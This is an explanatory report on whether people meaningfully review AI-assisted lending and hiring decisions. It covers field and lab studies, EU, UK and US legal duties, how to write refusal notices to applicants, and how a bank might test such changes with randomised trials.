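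Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents (AI systems that can act on their own) on its organisational or workflow charts. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that when an agent called Kevin makes an error, people at one firm ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

The researchers tested the effect of such labels in an experiment with flawed documents. All the managers reviewed the same drafts, but the researchers randomly told each one that the author was an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The label made no significant difference overall, but it did matter among managers whose organisations already had AI on their charts. The table shows these managers' results with the AI tool, followed by the estimated effect of the AI employee label.

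| Managers with AI on their organisation's charts | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The review score fell by about 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in errors found but omits that the effect appeared only in this subgroup. A reader could easily draw the unsupported conclusion that any company that names its AI will see worse reviews.

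The subgroup was also small. If its share among the 813 managers was the same as in the survey, about 60 of its members saw each label. Their employers may differ from others in ways that affected the results, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they grouped managers by industry, company size or use of AI. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, but ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so they might have trusted it as a familiar colleague. Familiarity probably does not fully explain the difference, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not review his work any worse.

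Asking for another review can be responsible, and the experiment paid managers to do it if they had caught fewer than half of the errors. But in a real company, whoever does that review may assume the first manager looked properly. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. A bank could go slightly further and name both an officer who answers for each decision and a manager who answers for the AI and its explanations, so that an officer who finds that the AI's reasons make no sense knows whom to tell.

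### Answering for decisions that someone else made

Making a person answerable for a decision works badly if that person cannot change it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. At a large German bank, which the researchers followed from 2019 to 2025, an AI approved or refused loans on its own. Loan officers could not override it, but they had to justify its decisions to customers.

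These officers received explanations, usually a few bullet points, but often could not make sense of them. The AI might give "unstable financial situation" as the reason for refusing someone with a steady income and no open loans. Admitting confusion would have made the officers look less expert, so many gave customers more familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when the AI had not given those reasons. Customers noticed that the reasons did not fit their finances, and some moved to another bank. The invented reasons also hid the explanations' faults from anyone who could have fixed them, and they may conflict with legal duties to give accurate reasons.

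Recruiters at a global consumer goods company, by contrast, enthusiastically adopted an AI tool that used data on past employees to predict how well candidates would suit the company. Across the three industries, employees rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged, and how they altered it depended largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince. We cannot tell from a field study like this how common such behaviour is elsewhere, but it is good evidence that accountability can lead people to hide an explanation as well as to read it.

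The German officers needed to be answerable for something they controlled. Their bank could have judged them on whether they passed on the AI's actual reasons and reported any that made no sense. It could have held the manager in charge of the AI responsible for the refusals. Where officers can override the AI, the bank can also judge them on the decision itself.

### Defensive paperwork

Critics of written reasons can fairly object that people will write whatever protects them. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians typed in three pilot studies, including one for the trial on unnecessary tests. The reasons averaged 29 characters, about the length of "risks and benefits discussed". Three physicians rated 29% of them as probably appropriate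 and 6% as probably inappropriate, but could not tell for the other 65%. In about a third of encounters, clinicians wrote nothing and let the record state that they had given no justification.

Requiring clinicians to justify an order may work even when the written reasons are poor, because clinicians who reconsider and cancel the order don't have to write one. In the pilot on unnecessary tests, clinicians answered only 21% of the alerts with a reason, yet similar alerts later reduced testing in the full trial. Knowing that they would have to write something a colleague could see may have influenced clinicians more than writing it did.

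This reply is less convincing for AI decisions. A clinician could avoid the paperwork by making the better choice, but an officer who must justify both acceptances and overrides has to do it either way. Any benefit must therefore come from thinking through the reason. This makes requiring reasons for both choices fairer than requiring them only for overrides, but the medical trials did not test that approach.

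People may also write what their manager wants to read. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led real advertising staff to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An officer whose manager championed the AI will find it easier to write reasons for accepting its results. The bank can reduce this pressure by assigning the audits to someone who has no stake in the AI's success and keeps her opinion of it to herself.

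The bank can also test whether written reasons are worth the time they take. It could require them from a random half of its officers and compare how many planted errors each half catches and how many correct results each half overrides. If the officers who write reasons do no better after a few months, the bank should drop the requirement and let them spend the time reading files.

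## Meeting legal duties to review and explain

A bank can drop written reasons that do no good, unless the law requires them. Laws on AI decisions impose three separate duties: to make an explanation available, to have a person properly review the decision, and to give reasons to the recipient of the decision. Only the second directly requires a reviewer to look at anything.

| Duty | What the bank does | If the officer never opens the explanation |
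|---|---|---|
| Make an explanation available | Puts a working "Reasons" link beside the score | The bank still complies |
| Have a person review the decision | Has an officer weigh the score and the file, with power to change the result | The bank complies only if he understood and weighed the score some other way |
| Give reasons to the recipient | Sends the applicant a letter with the main reasons | The bank still complies |

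Suppose a bank officer declines an applicant two seconds after seeing "high risk". The link to the explanation worked, and software can write the letter giving the applicant reasons. The bank's records would show that an explanation was available and that reasons were given, even though nobody at the bank had read the explanation or the letter.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most AI systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can interpret the output, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months. However, neither article requires a loan officer to open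 the explanation of a particular applicant's assessment.

For credit and hiring systems, the Act does not require the logs to record whether anyone opened an explanation. A bank that wants this record should ask for it in its contract with the supplier.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers serious harm from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

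The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

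The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender would be wise to prepare now for requests for explanations under Article 86.

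### Decisions that software makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The restriction may therefore still apply when an officer at the lender confirms every score from an outside agency.

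In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court decided what recipients can ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

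The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must still explain a complicated system, but a formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bank in the running example could write, "If your debt payments were 30% of your income instead of 45%, we would not have rated you high risk."

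A company that fears disclosure would reveal its trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. Lenders should therefore keep the data, score and explanation for each decision, and check that the explanation fits the model that produced the score. These records would not show that a reviewer had consulted the explanation, so the lender would also need a dated note of what the reviewer read and considered.

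The penalties for leaving people out of decisions can be very large. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine that the Dutch regulator announced in October 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the company did not tell drivers enough about how this worked. Uber has appealed. The board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that this will test whether human review is real, whatever employers call their tools.

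### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The rule took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). If a person is meaningfully involved, the organisation does not have to provide the special safeguards for automated decisions.

The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

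- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every person, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The guidance does not tell reviewers to open an explanation, but the loan officer would struggle to take into account the factors behind a score of 62 without something very similar. The ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, it still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

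Many employers already fall short of this standard. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrated on candidates the tool had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject the candidates.

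Average reviewing time can hide how unevenly a manager reviews candidates. Suppose she has four hours for 300 candidates, an average of 48 seconds each. If she spends six minutes on each of the 30 green candidates, that takes three hours and leaves about 13 seconds for each of the other 270. An employer that wants to prove it reviewed everyone should therefore record openings and reviewing time separately for each score band.

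An employer can instead let the software decide, but must then provide safeguards. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the employer must explain the individual decision and let the person ask for a human review afterwards. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty.

### California and Colorado

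Whether California's privacy regulations apply also depends on human involvement, because they cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has authority to make or change the decision. FTI Consulting's *Navigating Algorithmic Accountability Under CCPA Article 11* adds that ticking a box is not enough.

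Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Unless they qualify for the exception, they must notify people, explain the technology on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. California's privacy law exempts information that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law, so the test probably matters more to employers than to lenders. An employer relying on the exception should keep training records and a log of the explanations and other documents each reviewer opened.

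A Colorado law signed on 14 May 2026 takes a different approach. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, so it may still cover a decision when a person makes the final choice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

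Colorado's new AI law replaces a 2024 act that would have required annual impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the new law's main duties as telling consumers about the technology, explaining adverse outcomes, letting people correct their data and providing meaningful human review. Organisations must keep records for three years, as Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

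Besides three years of notices and letters, the file should record who reviewed a refusal, what they looked at, including the explanation, and whether they changed the result. The notices and letters alone would not prove that anyone had reviewed it.

### US credit refusals and New York's hiring law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally give the applicant the specific main reasons within 30 days, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Under the CFPB's official comment on this rule, if a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement and the officer refused someone on their own judgement, the reasons must relate to factors the officer actually reviewed.

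The bank therefore needs to know what the officer relied on, but this rule does not require him to read the AI's explanation. For consumer loans, lenders must keep the application and the refusal notice for 25 months. Those documents show what the bank told the applicant, so a bank that wants to know whether its officer opened the explanation needs a separate log.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires even less of reviewers, because nobody has to explain or review an individual decision. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing this in July 2023. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

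In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its managers give the score too little weight for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

Official enforcement has fallen short. A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller found that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A log of which parts of each application managers opened could help show how much weight they gave the score, but the law does not require one.

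### Records that show a reviewer looked

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What the reviewer must do | Record that would show he consulted the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversee the system, with training and authority to override | Openings before each decision, with the overseer's name |
| GDPR | In force | Take a real part in the decision, if the organisation says it is not automated | Dated note of what he read and weighed |
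| UK rules | In force, with detailed guidance still in draft | Weigh the relevant factors in every case | Openings and time spent, including for low scorers |
| California regulations | Existing users must comply by January 2027 | Interpret and analyse the output, if the business relies on the exception | Openings, other documents consulted and training |
| Colorado law | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Carry out a meaningful review | Evidence he consulted and whether he changed the result |
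| US credit rules | In force | Nothing specific | An opening log, which the rules do not require |
| New York City law | In force | Nothing specific | An opening log, which the law does not require |

A log showing that the officer opened the explanation is weak evidence by itself. The bank should also keep his training records, which show that he could have understood the reasons, and his case quota, which shows whether he had time to read them. If he had 90 seconds per application and the explanation takes 90 seconds to read, he cannot have read both the explanation and the file each time.

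The bank should also show that officers use their authority to override the AI, since a written policy only shows that they have it. Suppose an officer has handled 2,000 applications without overriding the AI once. If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, he has accepted about 160 errors. The bank would struggle to persuade a regulator that his review was meaningful, however many explanations he had opened. His results on planted cases would be better evidence.

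### Whether a human reviewer stops discrimination

Even proper human oversight may not achieve what lawmakers expect of it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested oversight with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI, which discriminated, or a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

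Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when the AI was fair, but their own prejudices still influenced them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

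The participants worked in the relevant professions and could reject the AI's advice, so an employer could have presented them as competent overseers with authority. The experiment used scenarios rather than real applicants, and it compared two kinds of AI rather than different explanations, so it cannot show whether reading the AI's reasons would have exposed the bias. The results are still a strong reason to remove bias from the AI before relying on staff to catch it, particularly since recruiters in the University of Washington experiment also followed a biased AI.

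### The case for and against mandates

Chan argues that organisations left to themselves may use too few explanations, because people avoid explanations that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. Employers can share this motive with their staff. In the earlier example, overrides prompted by unfairness cost the bank more than it gained from catching errors. A bank that looked only at its profit would not open the explanation, and the applicants harmed by that decision would have no say. A legal duty would also stop careful banks from losing business to faster rivals that skip the check.

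Recipients with a right to an explanation can expose faults that nobody inside the company had a reason to look for. The Austrian customer's case showed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her contradicted the assessment that lost her the contract. Without that right, she would probably have had no way to find this out.

Chan suggests that the EU AI Act may make it harder for decision-makers to use ignorance as an excuse. This seems optimistic for reviewers, because the Act requires them to be able to interpret the output, and they can have that ability without using it. A rule requiring the result of a fairness check to appear on the screen would be more likely to work, because reviewers could not leave the result unopened.

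The main objection to mandates is that organisations can comply without anyone reading the explanations. The managers in the ICO's case study had training and access but still rejected red candidates at a glance. The UK and Californian rules may encourage this, because an employer avoids the duties attached to automated decisions if it can say that a person was involved. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

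A mandate can also force people to read an explanation that makes their decisions worse. In the earlier example, where an explanation persuaded officers to accept errors, the bank lost $8.30 each time an officer opened it. If the law made officers read it for all 10,000 applications, the bank would lose $83,000 a year, and more applicants would suffer from mistakes that an officer might otherwise have caught. Lawmakers should not require reviewers to read an explanation unless tests show that it improves decisions.

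Chan's proposals for targeted mandates and auditor access avoid some of these problems. An auditor who can see the explanations for thousands of decisions is much more likely to notice that sex raises applicants' risk scores than an officer who sees one file at a time. The audit also doesn't depend on whether officers read anything. But an auditor working from the AI's data would miss the takeover of the applicant's employer, which appears only in her payslips. To address mistakes like this, a regulator could ask lenders to report how many planted errors their officers catch. The regulator would have to choose the errors itself, because lenders could otherwise plant only easy ones. None of the laws above requires such reporting.

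## Helping borrowers, applicants and patients open explanations

Recipients often have information about themselves that the AI and the reviewer lack. If the applicant in the running example learned that her short time in the job had counted against her, she could tell the bank that her employer had been taken over.

Asking for a correction or a review is usually urgent for a loan applicant, because she may accept a worse loan elsewhere while she waits. Paying down debt before she reapplies can take a year.

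Someone who is refused a loan may never read the explanation. In the US, it may arrive up to 30 days after the lender's decision, when she has already borrowed elsewhere. She may have to log in to a website she has used only once. The explanation may give a reason she can do nothing about, such as a short credit history. Or she may not want to read what the bank thinks of her, just as other people avoid unwelcome information. Researchers have tested what happens when organisations tell people that there is something to read, but few have studied fear of bad news among refused applicants.

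### Emailing borrowers about their credit scores

A FICO score is a widely used US estimate of how likely someone is to repay. In June 2015 Sallie Mae, a student-loan company, began showing borrowers their scores on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) used the launch to run an experiment with 406,994 borrowers, described in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* About nine in ten received quarterly emails with a link to the site. The rest received no emails but could view the same page if they found it.

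The page showed the borrower's score on a scale, with two reason codes such as "Number of accounts with delinquency". An algorithm produces the score, so the page was in effect a prediction with a very short explanation. The emails didn't include the score or the reason codes, so a borrower had to open the email, follow the link and log in to see them.

By the end of the first year, 48% of the emailed borrowers had opened at least one email, but only 21.4% had viewed the page, about 8 percentage points more than without the emails. After two years, 31.4% of emailed borrowers had viewed it, compared with 19.0% of those not emailed.

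The emails also reduced late payments. After a year, 17.5% of borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment, and the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower among those who did. Average FICO scores were 0.7 points higher in the email group, a very small gain on an average of 676. Most of the fall in late payments came from borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, whose rate fell by 3.2 percentage points.

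Homonoff and colleagues estimate that viewing the page cut a borrower's chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points, or about half. This assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to view the page, so that the whole improvement came from the extra 8% who looked. The emails may also have reminded people to pay, so the true effect of viewing could be smaller.

It is also unclear how much the reason codes contributed. About 30% of borrowers saw only reasons they could not act on, such as the age of their accounts, yet the emails reduced late payments among them too. In a survey that under 1% of borrowers answered, most respondents knew which habits help a credit score, whether or not they had received the emails. Those who had received them were less likely to overestimate their own score. Seeing the score may therefore have influenced borrowers more than seeing the reasons, and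 the experiment is better evidence for showing people a prediction about themselves than for explaining it.

### What happened when hospitals stopped emailing patients

A project called OpenNotes tested how much an email helps get patients to read their doctors' notes. Like borrowers, patients often have to log in to a separate website to read them. The notes differ from AI explanations because a clinician writes them after an appointment, and they describe a conversation the patient took part in.

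Mafi, Mejilla and colleagues (2016), in *Patients Learning to Read Their Doctors' Notes*, followed 14,360 patients for two years at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Geisinger in Pennsylvania. Patients received an email whenever a doctor signed a new note and, according to *Evaluating the impact of patients' online access to doctors' visit notes*, another two weeks before their next appointment suggesting that they reread earlier notes. Geisinger stopped emailing patients about new notes after the first year, while Beth Israel Deaconess continued.

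UCLA Health's *Doctors’ reminders help keep people more engaged in their health care* reports that viewing within 30 days was 53.7% at Beth Israel Deaconess and 60.9% at Geisinger in the first year. In the second year, it stayed about the same at Beth Israel Deaconess until a slight decline at the end, but fell to 13.2% at Geisinger. Mafi and colleagues did not assign the emails at random, so something else at Geisinger could have contributed. However, the fall began when the emails stopped, and it was far too large to be explained by fading curiosity, which would have affected Beth Israel Deaconess as well.

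Each of these emails announced a note the patient had not seen. The study therefore shows the value of telling people about something new, but it is much weaker evidence for reminding them again of a letter they have already ignored.

The emails did not work equally well for everyone. In Boston, white patients viewed 55.1% of their notes and black patients viewed 36.3%. Much of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for illness and other differences. A lender or hospital should compare viewing rates across groups, as it would for its own reviewers.

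Encouragement from a clinician may also help. In a later survey, *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, 60% of note readers whose clinicians had encouraged them had read at least four notes, compared with 46% of other note readers. But clinicians may mostly encourage patients who are already interested, and nearly all respondents had read notes.

### The missing evidence on job candidates

No published field study appears to have measured how often rejected candidates request or open explanations of AI decisions. The available research covers what candidates say they want.

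Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. Offering a "meaningful explanation" made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Offering human review after rejection added 15.6 points, and involving a person in the decision added about 27. People valued explanations about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%.

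Job seekers therefore value explanations for more than catching mistakes. But opening a rejection email on a bad day is much harder than choosing a system that offers an explanation, which takes no effort. An employer should not expect 12.8% of candidates, or any other particular share, to read its reasons.

New York's hiring law offers little more evidence. Candidates may have to request information about a tool's data in writing and wait up to 30 days for it (New York City, 2021). *Null Compliance* found that the law's disclosures were of limited benefit to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and use. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post, reports only two complaints to the city in two years. So few complaints are weak evidence that candidates don't care, because the state comptroller's audit found problems in how the city handled complaints,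 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### What recipients want to know

Job seekers interviewed for *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) wanted the reasoning behind their match score and specific advice on what to change. One complained of "the complete lack of meaningful feedback after rejections". They wanted an encouraging tone but worried that an AI would be too positive to be useful.

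People also ask questions that a list of features can't answer. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people questioned a researcher about either an Austrian system that predicts job seekers' prospects or a health-monitoring wristband. The participants were job seekers, older people and professionals who might use the systems. They asked what the system was for, how someone could correct it and whether there was a right of appeal. Some said they probably wouldn't engage with such a system even if it were used on them, in some cases because they believed their voice would not count. A better-written explanation will not persuade those people to engage unless the organisation can show that a reply might change something.

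Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (*A cold, technical decision-maker*, 2020) held workshops with 60 people in four countries and identified a related wish for what they call negotiability, meaning room to go beyond the formal criteria. The applicant with the takeover needs this because her employment date is correct, so she would have nothing to enter on a form that accepts only factual corrections.

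Counterfactuals should suit recipients well because they name something to change, but they were unpopular in two online studies by Ramon and colleagues. The researchers asked 216 and then 960 participants which explanation an imaginary customer would prefer. When the lender had approved the loan, participants favoured a ranking of features, perhaps because few people who have just got a loan want to know what would have led to a refusal. When the lender had refused it, no format was clearly more popular. These results give no reason to leave counterfactuals out of refusal letters or to put them first.

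Participants also preferred specific facts to general categories, so they would probably prefer "three missed payments" to "payment history". They generally liked explanations with six features better than those with three. The US regulator doubts that giving more than four reasons helps, and these preferences don't show whether it does, because people may like a longer explanation without using it any better.

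### When more detail hides the mistake

An experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether explanations help people spot errors. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five credit applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were right and three were wrong. Participants saw the applicant's true details, plus one of four explanations:

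- all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the average for past applicants
- only the features it used, with their importance and direction
- the features it used, with their importance, sources and averages
- the same again, with the exact decision rule

| | All data | Features used | Features with sources and averages | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a wrong fact | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
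| Noticed that one feature had outweighed everything else | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Noticed that the algorithm had ignored something relevant | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The wrong fact was a debt-collection account the applicant never had, and nearly everyone caught it whichever explanation they saw. The other errors were harder to catch. In one, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £280,000 because its rule didn't include income. People who saw the rule were the least likely to object. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule, not whether the rule made sense.

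People who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt more confident but made worse judgements overall. A bank that chooses between letters by asking customers how well informed they feel could therefore pick one that leads to worse judgements.

The participants had the true facts beside the explanation and had been warned to expect errors, so real applicants will probably miss more errors. The experiment can help a bank choose between explanations, but it does not measure how much any of them helps, because every group received an explanation.

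### Writing the notice

Together, these studies favour a notice that gives the decision, then the specific facts that counted most, then a way to reply. The bank in the running example might write:

> We have declined your application because our system rated it high risk. The main reasons were three missed payments in the past two years (from your credit report), debt payments of 45% of your income (from your credit report and payslips) and six months in your current job (from your application form). If any of this is wrong, or if there is something important we did not consider, you can reply by 31 January and a loan officer will review the decision.

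"Six months in your current job" is much more likely to prompt the applicant to mention the takeover than the standard phrase "Length of employment". The sources show her whom to contact about a mistake, but they may not help her notice one, since Belton and colleagues' participants caught the wrong fact equally well without them. The invitation to mention something else is for cases where the facts are right but the inference is wrong. Nobody has tested that invitation, but people scored low on noticing missing information, which suggests that they need the prompt.

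The counterfactual about her debt payments should come after the invitation to reply, so that she does not start paying down a loan when a five-minute message would be enough. The bank should also tell her that its model may change and when it makes sense to apply again. Günsberg and Kuhnen found that lenders in one loan marketplace penalise repeat applicants, so advice to reapply immediately could hurt her.

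### Sending it

The reasons should arrive with the decision. No experiment has varied the delay between a refusal and its reasons, but Sallie Mae's borrowers rarely opened an email more than two weeks old, and people who get the reasons late have less time to appeal. Split Pay's *Can you tell me the specific reason I was denied?* describes a lender that puts its reasons on the decision screen and in an email. But customers who reapply straight away see the reasons only after the second decision, when it is too late for an attempt that the reasons might have helped them improve.

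Putting the reasons in the message itself should reach more people than a link. In the Sallie Mae experiment, more than twice as many borrowers opened an email as viewed the page. Homonoff and colleagues never tested an email that contained the score, so the benefit of including the reasons is an inference. The main objection is privacy. Someone who shares an inbox may not want a partner to read about missed payments, and the rules of the FICO programme apparently required a password-protected page. A posted letter avoids the login, and so does an email to customers who have agreed to receive reasons that way. If the bank has to use a portal, the link should open the reasons directly after login. *Sharing Physician Notes Through an Electronic Portal* reports that Geisinger's emails did this for notes.

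The bank should always announce a new explanation, but it has less reason to keep sending reminders about an old one. Sallie Mae stopped emailing a randomly chosen group of borrowers after three quarters. A year later, the emails had raised viewing by 5.3 points in this group and by 10.9 points among borrowers who still received them. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in late payments or scores. Borrowers who first looked in the second year did not significantly change their behaviour either. One reminder shortly before the deadline for a review seems sensible, though this is untested.

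Persuasive wording is probably not worth much effort. Some of Sallie Mae's early emails described the consequences of a low score, and others said that many of the borrower's peers were building strong finances. Neither version got more people to look at their scores than the plain email did.

Finally, the notice should let the recipient act without searching for a form. *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* describes how Beth Israel Deaconess added a "My Feedback" link to patients' notes in a project to improve the accuracy of medical records. Split Pay lets refused customers connect another bank account and reapply once, but it tells them there is no separate review to appeal to, which is little help to someone whose refusal rests on a mistake. Job seekers say they value a human review, but no study here compared notices with and without an action. An action may not be essential,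 since Sallie Mae borrowers paid more reliably even when their reason codes gave them nothing to do.

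## Testing a change before adopting it

Many of the changes suggested so far are untested on AI explanations at work, and even a change that succeeded elsewhere may fail in a particular bank. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of the promising ideas tested at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft did not improve the measures they were designed to improve. A bank should therefore try a change on a random selection of its officers before introducing it for all of them.

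### Setting up the trial

The bank starts with one change that fits the cause it has found, such as adding the line about the payslips (described earlier) beside the link to the reasons. If it also cut the case quota that month, it could not tell which change had worked.

In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) gave cancer clinicians in Pennsylvania a weekly list of patients whom an AI rated at high risk of dying within six months, an email comparing each clinician with colleagues, and text reminders. The share of appointments with high-risk patients that included a conversation about the patient's wishes rose from 3.6% to 15.2%, but the researchers could not tell how much each part contributed.

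The bank then decides whether to randomise by application, officer or team. Randomising by application, so that half of each officer's cases show the new line, needs the fewest officers. But an officer who learns to check payslips will probably do so in his other cases too, which would hide part of the effect. In the cancer clinics, conversations also became more common with patients the AI had not flagged. A change that teaches people something should therefore be randomised by officer, or by team if colleagues copy one another.

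Teams may differ before the trial begins. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a New York hospital group randomly gave its practices different wordings of an alert about helping patients stop smoking. Clinicians acted on 27% of alerts that mentioned extra revenue and 21% of those that cited evidence, but the same practices had already acted on 26% and 21% under the old wording. After the researchers adjusted for differences between practices, no wording was significantly better. The bank should likewise record a few weeks of results before the trial.

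The main outcome should be the quality of officers' decisions, measured for example by the share of planted errors they catch, and the secondary outcome should be how often they open the explanations. Choosing one main outcome in advance matters because a bank that looks at 20 unrelated measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even when the change does nothing.

The bank also sets limits on harm. These are invented examples.

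| Harm | The trial stops if, compared with the old screen |
|---|---|
| Delay | The median decision takes over a minute longer |
| Wrongful overrides | Officers override correct results 2 percentage points more often |
| Unequal treatment | The gap between groups of applicants in errors caught widens by 5 points |

The second limit is based on the bank's costs. With the figures used earlier, catching 10 percentage points more of the AI's errors saves $16 per application (0.08 × 0.10 × $2,000). A rise of about 3.5 points in wrongful overrides would cancel that saving (0.92 × 0.035 × $500), so a limit of 2 points leaves a margin.

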